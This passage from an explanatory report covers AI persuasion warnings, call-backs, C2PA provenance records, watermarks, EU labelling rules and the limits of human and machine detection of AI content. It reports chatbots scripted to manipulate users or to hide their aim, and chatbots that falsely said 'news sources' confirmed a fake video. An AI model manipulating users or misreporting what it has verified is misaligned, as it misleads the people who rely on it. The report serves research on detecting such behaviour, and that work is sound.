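Almost everyone in all three groups realised they were talking to an AI, so the notice disclosing this gave them little new information. Those who were told the chatbot's aim became more aware that it was trying to persuade them and reported more counter-arguing, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. Their notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of knowing the aim.

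All these experiments measured opinions shortly after a warning and a single conversation. People may forget a warning or get used to seeing it. Orchinik and Rand also caution that their topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories.

Protecting people's opinions may not protect their behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that most changed behaviour, such as whether people signed a petition. In the housing experiment, people did choose which of two organisations should receive $100, but their choice was combined with their answers to four attitude questions.

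### Resistance and discernment

Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people discounted accurate arguments as much as misleading ones. Their result therefore shows resistance, meaning that the AI had less influence. It does not show discernment, which would mean that misleading conversations lost more of their influence than accurate ones.

Suppose that a misleading conversation and an accurate one each move people by 12 points, and compare two possible effects of a warning:

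| | No warning | Warning that causes uniform resistance | Warning that improves discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after a misleading conversation | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shift after an accurate conversation | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Advantage of the accurate conversation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A researcher who tested only the misleading conversation would find that both warnings halved its influence, but would miss the difference between the two warnings. A course that tests people only on fakes has the same problem.

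Resisting accurate and misleading persuasion equally can reduce discernment. If people shift their views by 16 points after an accurate conversation and 8 after a misleading one, halving both shifts reduces the difference between them from 8 points to 4.

Warnings sometimes weaken accurate arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists, under instructions not to deceive them. Some participants first read that the model was biased against their political party.

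The strongest version of this warning made the chatbot 28 per cent less effective at correcting the misconception. Among people who had firmly believed it, 34 per cent gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22 per cent who saw the strongest warning. Those who saw that warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they were not just ignoring it. They also trusted AI less afterwards.

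This 28 per cent is smaller than the 48 per cent in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but the gap is not evidence of discernment, because the two teams used different warnings and topics. People may respond differently to an accusation of party bias than to a general caution. A proper test of discernment would randomly assign people to an accurate or a misleading conversation on the same topic, with or without the same warning.

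### When uniform resistance is worth having

A warning that reduces all influence equally can still do more good than harm. Let q be the share of conversations that are misleading. Let H be the harm done by each point that a misleading conversation moves someone, and B the benefit of each point that an accurate one does. If both kinds of conversation are equally persuasive, uniform resistance is worthwhile when:

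q > B / (B + H)

The warning helps only if more than half of conversations are misleading, assuming a point of harm matters as much as a point of benefit. If harm matters three times as much, the threshold drops to a quarter.

The formula does not include the size of the reduction. If halving the AI's influence is worthwhile, removing it would be even better, and the person might do best to avoid the conversation unless they have another reason to have it. A warning is therefore easier to justify on one chatbot instructed to sell something than on every chatbot, including those that mostly help people with homework or recipes.

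On contested questions, some resistance to persuasion is reasonable even when every claim is true. A chatbot told to defend rent control will produce 20 facts in its favour, and would produce 20 against it if told to oppose it. Someone who knows this should give less weight to the number of facts, because that number depends more on the chatbot's instructions than on the policy's merits.

Resisting persuasion is also less risky when a decision can wait. A voter who is unsure about a chatbot's claims can look them up before election day. But someone with chest pain could come to serious harm if they dismiss a chatbot's advice to call an ambulance as an attempt to manipulate them.

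### Warnings during a conversation

A warning can also appear while the AI is trying to influence someone. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. At one point, it praised the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels. For some participants, a separate AI model monitored the conversation, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected manipulation. The dog named the suspected tactic and asked a question about it, which people could dismiss.

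People who saw these warnings followed 53.7 per cent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 per cent in a group without warnings. Thirteen per cent chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the other group. But they did not flag a significantly larger share of manipulative messages or report greater awareness of manipulation. They seem to have resisted without consciously recognising what the chatbot was doing. However, the dog gave them more help than a simple warning about the chatbot's motives would.

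Another group had to write a reply to the dog before continuing. They followed 63.0 per cent of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot establish which type of warning works better. It also doesn't show whether the dog improved discernment, because the compliance figures cover only the manipulative recommendations. The dog barked about four times per person at messages in which the researchers had scripted no manipulation, and people might have become just as reluctant to accept good suggestions.

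A warning can also do the reverse, lowering trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less than people who saw no banner, but were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. The results are consistent with a small benefit, but not with one as large as the quarter of a standard deviation that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for their notice.

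This may be because people have little desire to argue with someone who agrees with them. The chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments mostly opposed people's views, so people who had read the warning had something to argue against.

### When people do not know that it is an AI

A warning about language models protects only people who realise they are talking to one. Someone who gets a friendly text from what seems to be a campaign volunteer may remember the warning but see no reason to apply it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

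A notice inside the conversation could warn people that an AI may be trying to persuade them. But whoever runs the chatbot controls that notice, and a covert operator would have strong reason to leave it out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose can also mislead, and they recommend making such statements binding and open to audit.

A broader warning could avoid the problem by telling people to be careful with any stranger, human or AI, who contacts them about an election or money. But it would also make them more resistant to genuine volunteers and to their bank's real fraud team. Uniform resistance is harder to justify when a larger share of the speakers a warning covers are honest.

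## Checking the source instead of the content

Someone who gets a call claiming to be from their bank's fraud team can hang up and dial the number on the back of their bank card, so they don't have to either trust every such caller or trust none. The caller's voice and script, however convincing, don't affect who answers the bank's own line. Premise 1 of the argument from undetectable output, that a defence works by helping people sort items by inspection, therefore does not apply to an outside check like this one.

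### Calling back

To make a call-back, a person hangs up, finds a number the caller did not supply, dials it and asks whether the story is true. A fraudster can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but an outgoing call normally reaches whoever holds the number.

Calling someone back is a way to ask them whether a story is true. Deborah Del Mastro's call to her daughter did not reveal whether AI had produced the voice she had heard earlier, but she did not need to know that to check the story.

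The person still has to choose which number to call. A number saved in their phone years ago is a good choice, but one found through a web search may belong to the fraudster. A call-back can also fail if the fraudster has stolen the relative's phone, and it confirms nothing if nobody answers. A code word agreed beforehand helps if the phone has been stolen, because the thief would not know it.

Del Mastro had her daughter's number, but the caller had made her too afraid to call it. Lessons on calling back therefore need to prepare people for a caller who forbids them to hang up.

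### Reading what others say about a source

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar web page to find out what others say about its publisher. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew coined the term after watching professional fact-checkers, who tended to open new browser tabs soon after arriving at an unfamiliar site.

Suppose a nutrition institute publishes a page calling a sweetener harmless. The page's footnotes, clean design and confident prose might reassure a reader who stays on it, but AI can now produce all of these easily. A lateral reader searches for the institute's name and "funding", and finds a newspaper report that a sweetener manufacturer funds the institute.

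This tells the reader about the institute's reputation and motives, but an institute with a bad motive can still be right about the sweetener. The reader also has to decide which search results to believe. Lateral reading works poorly on an anonymous account that nobody has written about. A reader can instead look for other reports of the same event or for the original version of a picture. Few of the Reddit users in Elmas's study mentioned doing this.

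### How a signed record works

A picture can carry information about its source with it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with more than 300 members, publishes a standard for signed provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA (2025) describes a process that would run as follows:

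1. The camera writes statements about the picture, called assertions. One of them must list actions, such as "created" or "edited".
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's data, and stores it in another required assertion. Any change to the data would give a different hash.
3. It combines the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key.
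4. If it is online, it can add a time-stamp from an independent authority, which shows that the picture and its record existed at that moment.

If the newspaper's picture editor then crops the photograph, the editing software adds a new record and lists the original as an "ingredient". C2PA recommends adding a record after each significant event, such as exporting a picture from an editing program.

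A reader's software verifies the picture in four steps:

1. It finds the record and checks that it has the right format.
2. It recalculates the hash from the picture and compares it with the stored one.
3. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, which fails if anybody has altered the claim.
4. It checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list, and that the certificate was in force when the signer used it.

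docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, a page of documentation for C2PA software, lists three possible results: "invalid", "valid" and "trusted". A valid record is intact, but only a trusted one also has a certificate from a recognised authority. The difference matters because anyone can create a certificate. A fraudster could sign a fake picture in a news agency's name and get a "valid" result, but not a "trusted" one.

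### What a valid signature leaves open

A trusted signature shows who made a statement about a picture and that nobody has changed the picture or the statement since. The statement may still be false. C2PA says Content Credentials make no "value judgments" about whether provenance data is true.

The photographer could point the camera at a screen showing an AI-made flood, and the camera would accurately record that it had taken a photograph. The photographer could also stage a scene, or give a real picture a false caption. A signature therefore helps viewers judge where a picture came from, but they must still judge whether it is true and what the photographer intended. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how far people trust the signer.

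A viewer who distrusts the signer gains little from a signature. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* describes a missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people. Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. A signature from an Iranian broadcaster could confirm who released the video, but sceptical viewers would still want evidence from another source.

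The record of a picture's origin is only as reliable as the device that signed it. Young and colleagues work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, but they conclude that a conventional camera working offline cannot give high-confidence results because it is easy to hack. They recommend building a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware, into cameras and recorders. Devices that already support the C2PA standard include Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon.

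An accurate record can also mislead people. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a scenario from the Microsoft study in which an attacker takes a genuine photograph, makes a small edit with an AI tool and attaches a record that correctly mentions AI. People who see only that AI was involved may then dismiss a real event. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed. Photographers already have a milder version of this problem. Vít writes in *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* that social networks may put an "AI info" label on a picture taken with an ordinary camera.

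### When there is no signature

Support for the standard is growing. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). But many real pictures still have no signature, and others lose theirs when people share them. C2PA says social media platforms commonly remove or corrupt the records when they change a picture's size or quality. The picture looks the same, but its data has changed, so the hash no longer matches.

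How strongly a missing signature suggests that a picture is fake depends on how many real pictures keep theirs. Suppose that 10 per cent of the news pictures someone sees are fake, and that no fake has a trusted signature from a camera.

| Real pictures that still have a signature | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 69% |

In the top row, a missing signature hardly changes the viewer's estimate. It becomes a strong warning only when almost every real picture is signed.

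Near-universal signing would create a different problem, because some people have good reasons not to sign. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her C2PA-enabled software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the records it attaches to her footage might identify her. If she removes them, viewers who expect a signature may think the footage is fake.

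Software can sometimes recover a lost record. One method hides an identification number in the picture and keeps a copy of the record online, where a checker can use the number to find it. Another uses a fingerprint, a code based on the picture's general appearance that survives resizing. Two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match.

Young and colleagues tested how well combinations of signed records, hidden marks and fingerprints would withstand attack. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that only 20 of the 60 combinations they modelled gave high-confidence results. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results. Their report also describes a California law that will require large platforms to keep provenance data from January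 2027, where technically feasible.

### Watermarks

Hidden marks of this kind are called watermarks, and AI companies also use them to identify their own output. Google's SynthID is one example. Software watermarks an image by making tiny changes that people cannot see but a matching decoder can read.

One simple way to watermark text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves before the model chooses each word. The model then favours words from one half. Somebody writing without the key would use the favoured words about half the time. If the model uses them 70 per cent of the time, a 200-word text will contain about 140 of them instead of 100. That is more than five standard deviations above the 100 expected, so a human author would almost never reach it by chance.

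The same model would use about 14 favoured words in a 20-word message. A human author would use at least that many about 6 per cent of the time, which is too often to accuse someone fairly. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark by replacing favoured words with others. Young and colleagues report that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and work less well on short texts.

A watermark is evidence, but not proof, that a particular company's system made or altered an item, since an attacker might add a forged mark to a real photograph. A missing watermark is weak evidence that AI wasn't involved, because the item could come from a system that adds none, or somebody could have removed it. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove hidden marks from images and audio almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to be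 able to defeat watermarks, signed records and fingerprints.

A public checker also helps attackers, who can keep altering a picture until the checker no longer finds the mark. Some companies still offer one. OpenAI's checker searches images and audio files for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks, but it detects only output from OpenAI's own tools. If it finds nothing, the picture could still come from another company's generator.

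### Labels and the EU's marking rules

With a visible label, people don't need to use a checker. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to add hidden, machine-readable marks to the output. Those who use the AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Jonniaux's *AI Act* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems affected. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Companies can also choose to sign the European Commission's *Code of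 Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which offers a standard EU icon for labels.

The rules still leave a lot of AI output without a label or mark. They exempt standard editing, such as correcting grammar, and text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that content in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark. Fraudsters are also unlikely to label their fakes, and they can run an open-source generator on their own equipment.

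Suppose a person sees 1,000 pictures, of which 780 are real, 200 are AI-made for honest purposes and 20 are AI-made to deceive. If only the honest users add labels, AI pictures make up 2.5 per cent of the unlabelled pictures, compared with 22 per cent of all the pictures. But all 20 deceptive pictures are still there and unlabelled, so someone who relaxes because most AI pictures now have a label will be easier to deceive.

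A label also doesn't show why somebody used AI. Masnick objects that a single "AI" label lumps people who use AI to deceive with legitimate users, such as people who have a disability or are writing in a second language.

It is unclear how well people understand these signals. Young and colleagues report general confusion about what the methods are for and where they fail, and leave detailed study of how people use them to later work. They warn that people may trust a visible mark without checking the more reliable signed record. In related experiments, the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not clearly reduce a chatbot's influence, and labelled AI videos made Wolf and colleagues' participants doubt real ones.

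AI systems can misread labels as well. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a test in which the company NewsGuard showed the chatbot Grok a video with the visible logo of OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Grok described it as a news segment from "Sora News", which does not exist.

### Machine detectors for text

Signatures, watermarks and labels depend on an item's maker, or the tool they use, to add them. A machine detector does not need this cooperation because it inspects the item itself. But it is still an outside check for its user, who relies on the detector's result instead of their own reading.

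The best detectors of AI-written text are now very accurate. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested AI models and specialised detectors on 36,427 documents, including news, essays, fiction and peer reviews. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the entirely AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human-written English texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs and another for Google DeepMind.

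Carbon's results correspond to a d′ above 5. The heavy users of language models in the study by Russell and colleagues reached about 3.2, though they judged different texts. Readers who cannot recognise AI text themselves can therefore use a tool to do it. Checking 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed about as well as Carbon, costs around $27.

Such a low rate of false accusations matters most when AI text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles were AI-written, Carbon would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag about one human article, while even a skilled human reader would wrongly flag far more.

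Carbon may do less well on new material. It flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written, but if none were and the rate held generally, about a third of the articles Carbon flagged in the example would be human-written. The false-positive figures also exclude texts in other languages.

Detectors have more trouble with mixed authorship. When AI had rewritten or polished a person's text, the six leading closed models in a smaller sample detected its involvement 77 to 81 per cent of the time. This partly depends on what counts as AI involvement, because some of the edits changed only about 2 per cent of the words. A deceiver can also run drafts through a detector and publish one that passes.

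Even a perfect detector would leave the reader to find out whether an article is true.

### Machine detectors for video

Chatbots did much worse at detecting AI videos in NewsGuard's test. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl reported on 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims. They used a free tool to remove the visible watermark, then showed three chatbots each video with and without the watermark. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, so each chatbot got 40 questions per version.

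| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The failures include refusals to answer. The test shows that the chatbots missed most of these fakes, but it had no real videos, so it does not measure how well they separate real from fake. The chatbots disclosed in only 2.5 to 13 per cent of tests that they could not detect AI content. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT does not have this ability.

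These chatbots were the January versions of general-purpose models, which are not the best video detectors. The specialised detectors that Shykula and colleagues ran on newer clips did better, but their AUCs correspond to a d′ of only about 1.2. Those that Postiglione and colleagues tried on phone videos performed close to chance. Machine detection is therefore far less reliable for video than for text.

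A hidden watermark can partly make up for this. Gemini identified as AI-generated all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's image generator and stripped of their visible marks. Google says Gemini can check images for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, so Gemini probably read that. Five images are too few to estimate its accuracy, but reading a known mark is much easier than judging a video by its appearance.

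### Do these checks only move the trust?

A sceptic could object that every outside check replaces one difficult judgement with another, because people still have to choose which phone number, website, signer or detector to trust. People who cannot tell a fake video from a real one may also fail to recognise a fake fact-checking site. AI can produce the nutrition institute's web page, ten blogs that praise the institute and a fake detector that labels its videos authentic.

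One of the Sora videos in NewsGuard's test appeared to show an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini told the testers that "news sources" confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. A user who got this answer might think they had checked the video against independent reporting, when they had only received a false account of such a check.

Some trust always remains, as the sceptic says, but choosing whom to trust can be much easier than inspecting an item. To call back, Del Mastro only had to find her daughter in her contacts, which she had saved when nobody was pressuring her.

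People can also reuse a judgement about a source. Someone who inspects articles has to start again with each one, but a decision to trust a newspaper covers everything it publishes, so it is worth making carefully. Other people help correct mistakes. Rival journalists may expose a newspaper that publishes fakes, and C2PA can update its trust list after a security failure. Readers can benefit from these corrections even if they don't notice the fakes themselves.

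A simple calculation shows how well a person needs to choose. People judge AI-made faces with about 56 per cent accuracy on average, while the better algorithm in the study by Ebner's group was right about 97 per cent of the time. Let s be the chance that a person picks a tool as good as that one, and suppose that every other tool belongs to a deceiver and always gives the wrong answer. The person does better with a tool than by inspection when:

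0.97 × s > 0.56

People therefore need to choose a good tool more than about 58 per cent of the time. If the bad tools only guess, 13 per cent is enough. The figures come from different sets of faces, so these thresholds are only illustrative. They show that an outside check does not require perfect judgement about tools, but that it can do harm if deceivers control many of the tools people find.

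Deciding which source to trust is hardest when the deceiver supplies the means of checking, for example by including a "verification" link in the message. The deceiver can also create the pages that a search finds. Ten websites that agree are strong evidence only if they are run by independent organisations, and one person could have generated them all. A lateral reader is therefore safer starting from a newspaper or reference work they already knew than from the top search results.

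Choosing a detector also takes up-to-date knowledge. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early. In their tests, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who had written a text 55 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The advice never to ask a chatbot was therefore sound for text in 2024 but is now out of date. The NewsGuard results suggest that it was still sound for video in January 2026. Few people follow the field closely enough to know this, so a school or newsroom may do better to choose a tool for everyone who works there.

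Outside checks help least with a new source. A stranger's first video of an explosion may have no trusted signature, and nobody has yet written about the stranger or the event. Viewers in another country can wait for other reports, but a person who lives nearby may have to decide what to do before any arrive.

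## When a human stops being a reliable check

A human check is worth having if acting on the person's verdicts does less harm than believing everything, doubting everything, or relying on the best other check available. The accuracy this requires varies with the situation, so the same viewer may be worth consulting about a batch of suspect videos but not about messages from friends.

### A threshold for each decision

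As before, p is the share of items that are fake, B and D are the harms of believing a fake and doubting a real item, and H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates. Believing everything costs pB per item on average, and doubting everything costs (1 − p)D. Following the person's verdicts costs p(1 − H)B for the fakes they miss, plus (1 − p)FD for the real items they flag. This is the cheapest of the three policies when:

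(1 − H) / (1 − F) < ((1 − p) / p) × (D / B) < H / F

The middle term is the loss from doubting everything divided by the loss from believing everything. H / F is the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict: how many times as often the person says "fake" about a fake as about a real item. (1 − H) / (1 − F) is the same ratio for a "real" verdict. If the person is guessing, both ratios are 1, so the middle term cannot lie between them.

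Suppose a viewer catches 55.5 per cent of fakes and correctly accepts 68.1 per cent of real items. These assumed rates resemble published ones. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* reports that people usually recognise 60 to 75 per cent of real videos, and Stockner and colleagues found that people judge real faces more accurately than fake ones. The viewer's "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.555 / 0.319, or about 1.74, and the "real" verdict has one of about 0.65.

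| Share of items that are fake | Chance of a fake after a "fake" verdict | Chance of a fake after a "real" verdict | Verdict worth following if believing a fake is this many times worse than doubting a real item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 40% | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 10% | 16% | 7% | 5 to 14 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.7% | 57 to 150 |

In the middle row, items that look fake are still real 84 per cent of the time. If believing a fake is only twice as bad as doubting a real item, the viewer should therefore believe everything. If believing a fake is 50 times as bad, the viewer should doubt everything, including items that look real. The viewer's judgement of what looks real is useful only between those extremes.

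Better judges are useful over a wider range of relative harms. In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants correctly judged 86 per cent of real videos and 72 per cent of deepfakes with computer-generated speech. If 10 per cent of the videos were fake, their verdicts would be worth following when believing a fake was about 2 to 28 times as bad as doubting a real video. For the heavy users of language models who judged GPT-4o's articles, the range would be from 0.4 to about 118 times as bad.

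The calculation treats every verdict as a yes or no, which ignores how confident people are. Postiglione and colleagues asked participants how sure they were about each video, on a scale from 0.5 (unsure) to 1 (certain). In one of their two video collections, confidence averaged 0.87 for correct answers and 0.74 for wrong ones. "Definitely fake" can therefore justify action where "probably fake" would not.

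How useful a person's judgement is also depends on what other checks are available. Suppose that 1 in 100 distress calls is fake, that believing a fake one costs $5,400, as it cost Deborah Del Mastro, and that calling the relative back takes $5 worth of trouble. Skipping the callback when a voice sounds real would then make sense only if the listener judged fake voices to be real less than about 9% as often as real ones. Ordinary listeners are far from that accurate, so the best policy is to call back every time, however genuine the voice sounds.

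### When the deceiver can try again

A deceiver who fails can usually send another fake. If the viewer in the example independently catches each fake 55.5 per cent of the time, the chance of catching five in a row is 0.555⁵, or about 5 per cent, so at least one gets through about 95 per cent of the time.

| Share of fakes caught | At least one of 1 gets through | At least one of 5 | At least one of 20 |
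|---|---|---|---|
| 55.5% (the viewer in the example) | 44.5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 92.7% (heavy users, GPT-4o articles) | 7% | 32% | 78% |
| 97% (best text detectors) | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Attempts are rarely independent. Someone who doesn't know the right cue may miss all five fakes for the same reason, and someone who catches the first may be more careful with the rest. If the viewer always caught either all five or none, at least one fake would get through only 44.5 per cent of the time. But the deceiver can also learn, by dropping the versions that fail.

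Defenders have an advantage when a single catch protects everyone. Suppose five colleagues receive the same fraudulent email and any of them can have it blocked. If each independently catches it 55.5 per cent of the time, at least one will do so 98 per cent of the time. But there is also an 85 per cent chance that at least one of them will flag any given genuine email, so an office can use such alarms only if somebody can check them with little effort before blocking anything.

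### The best any detector could do

People might fail to detect AI output because they overlook how it differs from human work, or because it hardly differs. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues worked out how well any detector could do, whether person or machine.

Their limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. For any set of possible texts, there is some chance that an AI text belongs to it and some chance that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all such sets. It is 0 when AI and human text have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap.

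The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Drawing the highest ROC curve that this rule allows and measuring the area under it gives:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595, which is close to guessing. With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.875. Accusing people of cheating requires a much higher TV. A detector that catches 90 per cent of AI essays while flagging 1 per cent of human ones is possible only if the TV is at least 0.89.

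Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data and from four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In these tests, larger models came closer to the text they imitated. Later models have not become undetectable by this measure. A detector's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate is a lower limit on TV, and for the texts that Desai and colleagues tested, Gemini 4 Carbon's results give a lower limit of about 0.97.

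That figure covers ordinary output, but a deceiver can rework a text to make it less distinctive. When Sadasivan and colleagues used software to paraphrase watermarked articles several times, the share that a watermark detector caught fell from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent, at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This result is for one detector and doesn't show that every detector would fail.

### More samples

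Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small total variation distance between human and AI text makes detection hard only for someone with a single short text. Anyone investigating a suspected bot on social media, for example, can read hundreds of its posts.

Suppose 55 per cent of AI posts and 45 per cent of human posts contain a certain turn of phrase, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a single post gives an AUC of only 0.55. Out of 100 independent posts, a bot would use the phrase in about 55 and a person in about 45, each with a standard deviation of about 5. These averages are two standard deviations apart, so the AUC is about 0.92. With 400 posts it is above 0.99.

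In general, the number of samples that Chakraborty and colleagues' result calls for grows in proportion to

(1 / TV²) × ln(1 / (1 − A))

where A is the AUC that the investigator wants. Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples. As long as TV is above zero, some number is enough.

This does not contradict the limit on AUC, which applies to whatever counts as one item. A hundred posts taken together also count as one item, with a much larger TV than a single post.

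The experiments in the reply mostly agree with the theory. Several detectors improved from near chance to an AUC of about 0.9 as they received longer passages. Paraphrasing made them worse, but longer passages still helped. However, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. Under the signal detection model, a second independent text should raise it only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra text probably contributed.

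More samples help only if they all come from the same source and each adds something new. Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires more samples when they depend on one another, as sentences on the same topic do. A deceiver can also post just once from each of a thousand accounts. A teacher with one essay, or a parent with one phone call, may never get a second sample.

### Why people reach chance first

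Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the ideal detector compares how probable a text is as AI output with how probable it is as human writing. Readers cannot calculate these probabilities. They notice only some features of a text and may misinterpret those.

People can therefore do no better than chance when AI output is still far from undetectable. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers were close to chance on articles for which the heavy users' results imply that an AUC of at least 0.94 was possible. Student volunteers could not tell silent LTX 2.3 clips from real footage, but the automated detectors' results imply a TV of at least 0.37 for those clips.

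Looking at more samples does not help someone who perceives no difference between human and AI output, because no sample gives them any information about its origin. A tool can help by making the difference visible. *As good as chance* found an average accuracy of 65.1 per cent in experiments with methods such as feedback, AI support and "caricatures" of deepfakes, which exaggerate their distortions.

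### Groups and shared errors

Several people judging one item can do what several samples do for one person. If n people each have the same d′, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their impressions gives the group:

group d′ = d′ × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

The viewer in the example has a d′ of about 0.6. Groups of such viewers would do as follows:

| Correlation between errors | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | Any number |
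|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Twenty mediocre judges nearly match one of the heavy users if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, adding judges beyond the first few barely helps. Errors become correlated when people learn the same tips or fall for the same trick, so a course that gives a whole office one checklist could raise each person's skill while making the group less useful.

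A majority vote can even be less accurate than one person's judgement. Untrained people in the study by Gray and colleagues picked the AI face out of a pair only 42 per cent of the time. If 21 such people voted independently, the majority would be right about 23 per cent of the time.

Postiglione and colleagues tested groups of people and groups of machine detectors on a standard set of deepfakes made from YouTube footage and on the everyday phone videos. About six people and up to 95 detectors judged each video. A formula combined the answers within each group, giving more weight to members that had done well on other videos. The hybrid verdict was the plain average of the two groups' combined answers.

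| Accuracy | YouTube footage | Phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Group of people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Group of detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Hybrid of both groups | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Groups of people did much better than individuals on both collections. Adding the detectors helped with the YouTube footage but made no real difference with the phone videos.

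Postiglione and colleagues conclude that human and machine errors are independent, because no video led both groups to a confidently wrong answer. This is weak evidence, because such errors were so rare that an overlap was unlikely anyway. On the YouTube footage, people were confidently wrong on 19 of 1,000 videos and the detectors on one. The hybrid also made no confident errors, but some of that improvement is automatic, because averaging a confident answer with a hesitant one produces a less confident answer.

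The hybrid's overall results are better evidence. On the YouTube footage, the human group had an AUC of 0.952 and the detectors 0.949. The signal detection model predicts that averaging the two would give an AUC of 0.990 if their errors were fully independent, and the hybrid's actual AUC was 0.988. People and detectors therefore seem to have made mostly different mistakes on these videos.

On the phone videos, the human group's AUC was 0.979 and the detectors' was 0.697. Even with independent errors and ideal weights, adding detectors this weak could have raised the combined AUC only to about 0.982.

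### When a person has the last word

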